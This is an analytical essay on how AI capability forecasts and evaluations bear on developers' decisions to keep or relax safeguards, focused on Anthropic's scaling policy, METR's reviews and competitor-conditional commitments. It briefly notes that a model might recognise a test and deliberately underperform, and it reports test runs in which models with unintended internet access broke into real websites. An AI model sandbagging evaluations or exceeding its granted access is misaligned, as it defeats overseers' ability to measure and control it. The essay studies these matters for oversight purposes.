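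An event with a 2.3 per cent chance happens about once in 43 times, so this failure alone would prove little. But participants had also given low probabilities to the scores that models reached on three other tests. The superforecasters had a better record than the experts on other subjects but did worse on AI.

The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) bears more directly on decisions about safeguards. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when an AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected it to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, so anyone who had postponed a safeguard until 2030 because of this forecast would have been about five years late.

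People also underestimate progress when they take a low score on a new test to mean that success is far away. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best model scored about 5 per cent when the test launched in July 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

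ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the puzzles and that leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Cotra revised her own forecast within two months. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be below 15 and a one in five chance that it would be above 40. After Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, even though she had already set the first one above the long-run trend in case progress had sped up. The tests METR had when she made the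 original forecast became unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could use them to score it.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI could be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was not writing 90 per cent of the world's code. Amodei then said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, a restriction he hadn't made in March. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports the company's figure from a securities filing. The figure firmly supports the forecast inside one unusually eager company, but a year after the latest date Amodei gave for reaching 90 per cent.

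ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a milder error. He had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was still faster than before, with a doubling time of 135 days against 185 in 2024. A model passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months after the date he had thought possible.

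Progress also fell behind *AI 2027* early on. In the forum thread that reported GPT-5's time horizon, another contributor pointed out that the scenario had models scoring 85 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of August 2025, and the best score was 75. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding about three years later than *AI 2027* had. In April 2026 its forecasters moved their dates earlier.

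By November 2026, people could cite the same scenario as too slow or too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam found that the scenario implied task lengths more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz compared the speed of research and Naam compared how much work a model can do unsupervised. A forecast as broad as "AGI by 2027" has no single result to check, so a safeguard should depend on a forecast about a particular ability.

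Some predictions were roughly right. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, that it had met the target, including on tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI set the target, did the work and judged the result. Two months later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents in a second OpenAI study completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

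These are the cases people noticed, so forecasters are probably badly wrong less often than the cases suggest. They still show that an error of a year is common and an error of five years is possible. A developer who needs 18 months to build a safeguard and expects to need it in two years has only six months to spare, so even a one-year error could leave the safeguard unfinished when it is needed.

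### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the launch went badly, with technical faults and unpopular changes to the model's personality. Within a week, commentators were saying that AI was reaching its limits.

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He meant predictions of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. He observed that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that models were specialising, and he argued that none of this should happen if one model were taking off. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post in full.

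He also concluded from this that no single company would control AI, because five American companies were competing. He said open models, which anyone can download, offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost. He considered predictions of mass job losses overhyped because people still had to give models their goals, prompt them and check their work.

Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in the models and did not say that progress had stopped. He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a caveat that Axios included in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. But he did not say what observation would change his mind, so the caveat gave nobody a reason to re-examine his assessment.

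The argument was weaker than it appeared even at the time. Similar scores count against a take-off by a single company, but several companies could accelerate together. Under the theory, take-off begins once models can do much of the work of AI research. They could not do that in August 2025, so the lack of a take-off by then was weak evidence against a later one. GPT-5 was also no evidence of a slowdown. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that week that the model was not much bigger than its predecessors and that its time horizon was on the existing trend.

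Transformer expected the story to affect policy anyway. Policymakers would hear that a slowdown was inevitable and see less urgency in preparing for powerful AI, and people like Sacks would have "a false sense of security". Sacks had not proposed removing any particular rule. He said his worry about safety work was that governments and companies might use it for censorship.

It is hard to find a safeguard that was removed because of the slowdown story. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), published two days after Sacks's post, describes a retreat that was already well under way. Vice President Vance had attacked AI regulation in February, Congress had considered banning most state AI laws, and the White House's July plan had a section on removing "Onerous Regulation". Kraus attributes the retreat to the Trump administration, competition with China, lobbying and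 growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Officials who want fewer rules because AI is so valuable would probably not have changed course if GPT-5 had been more impressive. By the test of whether a different forecast would have changed the decision, cost and competition mostly drove this stand-down, and the slowdown story became an extra argument for it.

Over the next fifteen months, some of Sacks's claims held up well. Anthropic and OpenAI were still close in November 2026, when their best public models roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Open models also became important, although the ones American companies adopted were often Chinese. Two US House committee chairs called this a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

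His claim about jobs has held up so far. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, noted a 140 per cent jump in American layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates". But unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America, which does not suggest mass job losses.

People also still choose the goals, as OpenAI says of its own research, but they do less of the work than before. Sacks wrote that every output had to be checked and the process repeated, but by late 2026 agents were finishing nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

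The claim about take-off has held up worst. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such forecasts have often been wrong, and nobody has yet seen a model improve itself without people. Still, the danger that Sacks had treated as disproved was an open question fifteen months later.

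### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, to manage risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus on AI. In 2026 the Parliament and the member states settled on December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

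The Commission's stated reasons for delay were that the technical standards companies needed were late, that many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities, and that companies would face unnecessary costs if their duties began before these were in place. None of these reasons was a forecast that AI would progress slowly or do little harm. The pressure for delay also began before GPT-5. Kraus reports that in the first half of 2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rules and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm from AI.

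The Commission had a reasonable case. A duty that companies don't know how to meet, and that nobody enforces, prevents little harm, so its break-even risk is high. The EU also left in force the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025. And unlike the Ten Year Rule in its later form, the postponement ends on a fixed date, so the EU would have to act to extend it.

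People will go on using these systems for hiring and lending while the duties are postponed, and applicants whom the software wrongly rejects will be harmed. Better forecasts of AI capability would not help these applicants, but finishing the standards would, because the same argument will justify postponing the duties a second time if the standards are late again.

### From capability to harm

Even a perfect capability forecast would not give the probability of harm. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. If AI could match the virologists, they put it at 1.5 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if governments also required checks on orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models against misuse. On those figures, the safeguards would save at least 1,100 lives a year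 on average. The same experts separately estimated when AI would reach that capability and were wrong by about five years, so their risk estimates deserve some doubt too.

Tests of existing models have a different limitation, since a model may fail a dangerous task simply because the testers used it badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Its best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in an early test. With better tools from other researchers, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra show that tools still make a large difference.

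Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for forecasts. Developers hope to see a weaker, related ability before the dangerous one appears, but the two may appear together, or both may appear between rounds of testing. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

They allow one important exception. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers need only be better than the criminals at getting results from it. A developer can give its testers a version without safety training and can retrain the model on the dangerous task. If amateurs have neither advantage, a failure by good testers is decent evidence that amateurs will fail too. The exception no longer applies if somebody steals or publishes the weights, and it does not cover a foreign intelligence service with its own experts.

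Tests can also make models look more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, than they are. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks, though the two were almost level on benchmarks. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) describes a similar pattern, which its subtitle calls a "jagged frontier". According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents monitored training runs well but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

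Models' weakness at open-ended work may not last. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The weakness also limits some dangers more than others. Developers train models most effectively on work that a computer can mark, and a break-in is easy to mark because the intruder either gets into the system or doesn't. Somebody trying to make a pathogen has to wait days for laboratory results and then work out what went wrong. Poor open-ended work is therefore a better reason to expect delay in biological misuse than in hacking, and it doesn't justify postponing a cybersecurity safeguard.

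## How AI developers decide that a safeguard is not needed

Test scores alone don't determine whether a safeguard is needed, so someone at the company has to argue, from the scores and whatever else the staff know, that a model is still too weak to need stronger protection. Anthropic's arguments of this kind are unusually easy to judge because the company has published them and let METR examine some of the evidence.

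### The rule-out argument, step by step

The developer starts with a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean asking them to build a weapon.

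Testers give the model tasks that are easier than making a weapon but necessary for it, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. If the model fails these even with good tools and many attempts, it presumably can't make the weapon. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer may also survey its staff.

The developer then needs a margin: the model has to be far enough below the threshold for the conclusion to hold until the next full set of tests. Before then, users will find better ways of working with the model, and the developer will train a stronger one.

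Finally, the developer decides whether it can deploy the model without stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed this if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company could deploy it once the stronger safeguards were in place.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently the company uses it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much models would improve, explaining that the science of testing was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be.

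A numerical buffer is useful because it lets a developer calculate how much time it has. In an example in the current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the normal rate and about five at the doubled rate. A developer with only an informal margin can easily miss that it has lost half its time.

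A model that fails the easy tests is probably safe to leave without the extra safeguard. But once models saturate the tests, meaning that they score near the maximum, the results can't show whether the models are able to do the dangerous thing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to argue that a model is acceptably safe. The developer can try to show that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Both take more work than showing that the model is too weak to cause harm. Anthropic's policy allows a simple argument that the model is too weak while a risk is merely plausible, but calls for evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's behaviour as the risk gets harder to rule out.

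### Switching a safeguard on because of doubt

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could help amateurs make weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had this ability, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not get the new safeguards.

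ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and better security against theft of the model's weights.

The decision put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted the safeguards off. If the staff had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, a company acting on its best guess would have left ASL-3 off, while one that had to rule out that possibility would have switched it on. The cost-loss rule can justify switching on safeguards even when the probability that a model has reached the threshold is far below 50 per cent.

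Eight days before the release, which had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic revised the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. According to the policy's changelog, the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing will make people suspect that Anthropic fitted the standard to what it could already do.

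### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, because AI that does most of the work of improving AI could bring on every other danger faster than people can prepare. In its first regular risk report, published in February 2026, the company argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

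Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 1 per cent chance and a 45 per cent chance. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic would have received sixteen reassuring answers about a model with a substantial chance of crossing the threshold.

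Five of the sixteen did not choose that answer at first, and their answers implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think anyone applied strong pressure, but it pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

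One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

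METR had further complaints about the survey.

- The heading above the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards a low answer.
- METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.
- Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up. AI could do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

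METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. METR's own tests supported this conclusion, and in the months since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research.

The conclusion was therefore probably right, but much of the evidence for it arrived after the decision. A developer can't count on such evidence when deciding, because it appears only if the developer goes ahead and nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's fallback was also modest, since it would only have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less sure that the model fell short. The extra analysis is a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so by the cost-loss rule only strong evidence should have excused the company from it.

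The reviewers were not fully independent. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions, and METR has said it wants to remove such vetoes from future reviews. METR also wrote a second version of the review to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but advises people to read the original.

METR suggested adding an answer option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people write any percentage. It also recommended surveying a larger sample, wording the questions neutrally and using earlier warning signs, such as spending on research and the efficiency of the company's algorithms.

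### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under the July version, which is still in force, the threshold is met if the company determines that either of two conditions holds.

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times the cost of the staff.
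2. The company observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI, and double the rate it would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one year, which is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra explains that better models come from computing power as well as ideas, and that finding ideas takes experiments as well as labour. Under simple assumptions about these inputs, she estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double progress, and perhaps ten times as fast once they have used up the easier ideas. Researchers feeling three times as productive is therefore not a sign that the company has crossed the threshold.

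The July revision clarified that the company has not crossed the threshold if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant because ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect when AI starts improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that this has proved hard to define.

The timing invites suspicion, because the next risk report covered models up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He objects more generally that changing a rule in response to a pending event should be much harder than it is. If a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way round it. He also thinks a developer would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold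 even if it was technically below it.

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before because the models had saturated its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had a more powerful internal model it did not plan to release, and saw signs that AI was accelerating research.

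In the published report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident unpublished version. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

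"Not yet" was a best guess, but it did not rule out that the threshold had been crossed. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold, and 1.97 was clearly too close to 2 for that. Under the current policy, the company crosses this threshold only when it determines that it has, so the threshold remains uncrossed while the company is unsure. The threshold also covers progress that the company expects, and if the pace was just below double in July and rising, it was natural to expect it to pass double soon.

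The August report also gave reasons to doubt that Anthropic would notice a mistake quickly. It disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz describes another lapse, in which models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three of them. Anthropic found this only after a similar problem at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Both cases support publishing the reports, since outsiders probably would not have known about the lapses otherwise.

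### Twice as fast, more or less

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's next, much deeper investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

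By comparison, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. METR published the review in October, and the reviewers described it as relatively lightweight.

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. It compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

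| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| The index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

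The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. Treating it as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. The figure is probably not yet double, but the data can't rule that out, so the company's conclusion depends on whether its policy requires a doubling to be improbable or ruled out.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

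Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could cause the harm that the threshold exists to prevent. But a company that wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive was behind the redactions.

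Even the public part depended on access that outsiders normally lack. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk is high. Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

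Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and early that month it told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and on its general pace of progress, rather than on observations of its current models. A day earlier, in the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

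This is a cautious use of a capability forecast. A company that waits until it has observed doubled progress will start work on its safeguards with half the time it had planned on, so it is sensible to let an expectation of doubled progress meet the threshold. But nobody outside the company can say when it should have formed that expectation. It could have done so in August, on METR's reading.

### What crossing the threshold changed

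Now that the models have crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy classes them as "highly capable". This classification requires a full external review whenever a risk report on the models has significant redactions. It also activates some commitments that depend on what competitors do, but not a fixed list of protections.

The stricter safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry. They include security that can stop well-funded attackers, even those backed by the most capable states, and controls that even the company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic plans steps in that direction, such as researching better security and keeping central logs of all critical AI development work, but says it can't commit on its own to following the recommendations.

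On 30 November Anthropic went further than this threshold required. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's leaders decided on the pause and can decide to end it. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

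### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a firmer promise in Anthropic's earlier policies, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this promise when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. If one developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found lists of required controls too rigid for capabilities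 that don't exist yet, so it now asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

The competition argument has some merit, but it means the rewrite stood down a safeguard because of a forecast. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The company dropped the promise for all cases, then restored parts of it under stated conditions. It could instead have kept the promise and added an exception for when a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

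| If Anthropic has | It will |
|---|---|
| A highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue that their risks are contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
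| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These conditions put the burden of proof on the case for delay, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It admits that it will often lack this information. With Anthropic and OpenAI nearly level in November 2026, the first row could hardly apply. The second row does not apply if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless or secretive.

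The rewrite has one useful procedural check. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of the competition. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the risk report.

### Rivals, reference models and forecasts

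OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

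This reasoning holds for a single case, because blocking help that criminals can already get elsewhere prevents little harm, so the break-even risk for that safeguard rises. But when several companies reason this way, they can weaken each other's safeguards. Suppose a careless company's filters stop 60 per cent of dangerous requests, while those of two careful companies stop 95 per cent. If each careful company may fall to just above the careless one, both can drop to 61 per cent. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards weaken together. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds.

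Google DeepMind made a looser commitment in the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It was more careful about the safety margin in its early-warning tests. The company sets an alert threshold that is triggered if a model might reach a critical level of ability before the next round of tests. This is better than an informal estimate, provided that the company tests often enough to keep up with faster progress.

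The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It compares a developer's new model with a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment, and whose risks the developer found acceptable. A developer may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if

- it foresees no materially different route to harm;
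- the model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- it knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk.

If quick benchmarks suggest that a new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed for a given risk, the developer can skip some work, such as hiring independent evaluators for that risk. This is a sensible way to avoid keeping safeguards that aren't needed, because repeating an expensive assessment for a slightly smaller version of a tested model would teach nobody much. An assessed model is also a much better standard than whatever a rival has released. But the comparison inherits any mistake in the original assessment, and leading models tend to saturate quick benchmarks. If both models score 99 per cent, it is hard to tell from the scores which is more dangerous.

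The Code also requires developers to forecast, for risk levels defined by capability, when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability for each, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Developers must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, in case tests underestimate the model or it improves after testing. The forecasts go to the EU's AI Office, which could build up the record of past accuracy that the second check requires.

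### How graders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

The criteria for evidence fall mostly under risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures its risk against that limit. The median score in this area was 17 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 39 per cent, the lowest of the four areas graded. The equivalent figure for governance was 75 per cent.

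All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Without a figure for tolerable risk, a developer can't work out how strong its rule-out argument has to be, and an outsider can't show that the argument is too weak.

The scores are harsh partly because of the standard the graders used. Aviation and nuclear engineers had decades of accidents to learn from, and one of the graders had helped write the standard. The graders also scored companies' written promises, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. For example, Anthropic's August report contained far more detail than its policy required, according to Mowshowitz.

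Written promises are starting to have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be very hard to prove if the company had promised only to consider pausing "as appropriate", rather than to pause at a stated level of risk.

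## Judging a proposal to relax an AI safeguard

There is no agreed standard of evidence for deciding whether to relax an AI safeguard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Researchers have proposed several standards, and they disagree about how far governments should act before the evidence is available.

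### Proposed standards

Bengio and colleagues describe a safety case as the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, so if it is unconvincing, the safeguard stays. Rule-out arguments are a simple kind of safety case. Engineers in older industries often have to meet numerical limits on failure, but Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A safety case for AI therefore depends heavily on its authors' judgement.

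*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish the assumptions behind that judgement and have outside experts review them. A developer that relies on forecasts assumes, among other things, that warning signs will appear in time and that the forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart thought that nobody in 2024 could rigorously justify the assumption about warning signs. Forecasters had no track record to support their accuracy, and might not get one if models become dangerous within a few generations.

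They would halt development whenever a developer could not justify its assumptions. Applied strictly, that rule would probably have stopped the leading companies in 2024. The rule is much milder when applied to relaxing one safeguard, because a developer that cannot justify its assumptions only has to keep the protection it had already planned.

Holden Karnofsky described a simpler arrangement in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises in advance to add certain protections if a model gains a certain ability. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. People can agree on this early because the developer doesn't have to add the protections until the condition is met. But if a protection takes six months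 to build and the developer starts only when the ability appears, the protection will be six months late.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the forecast risk rose above a set level, the developer would most likely have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

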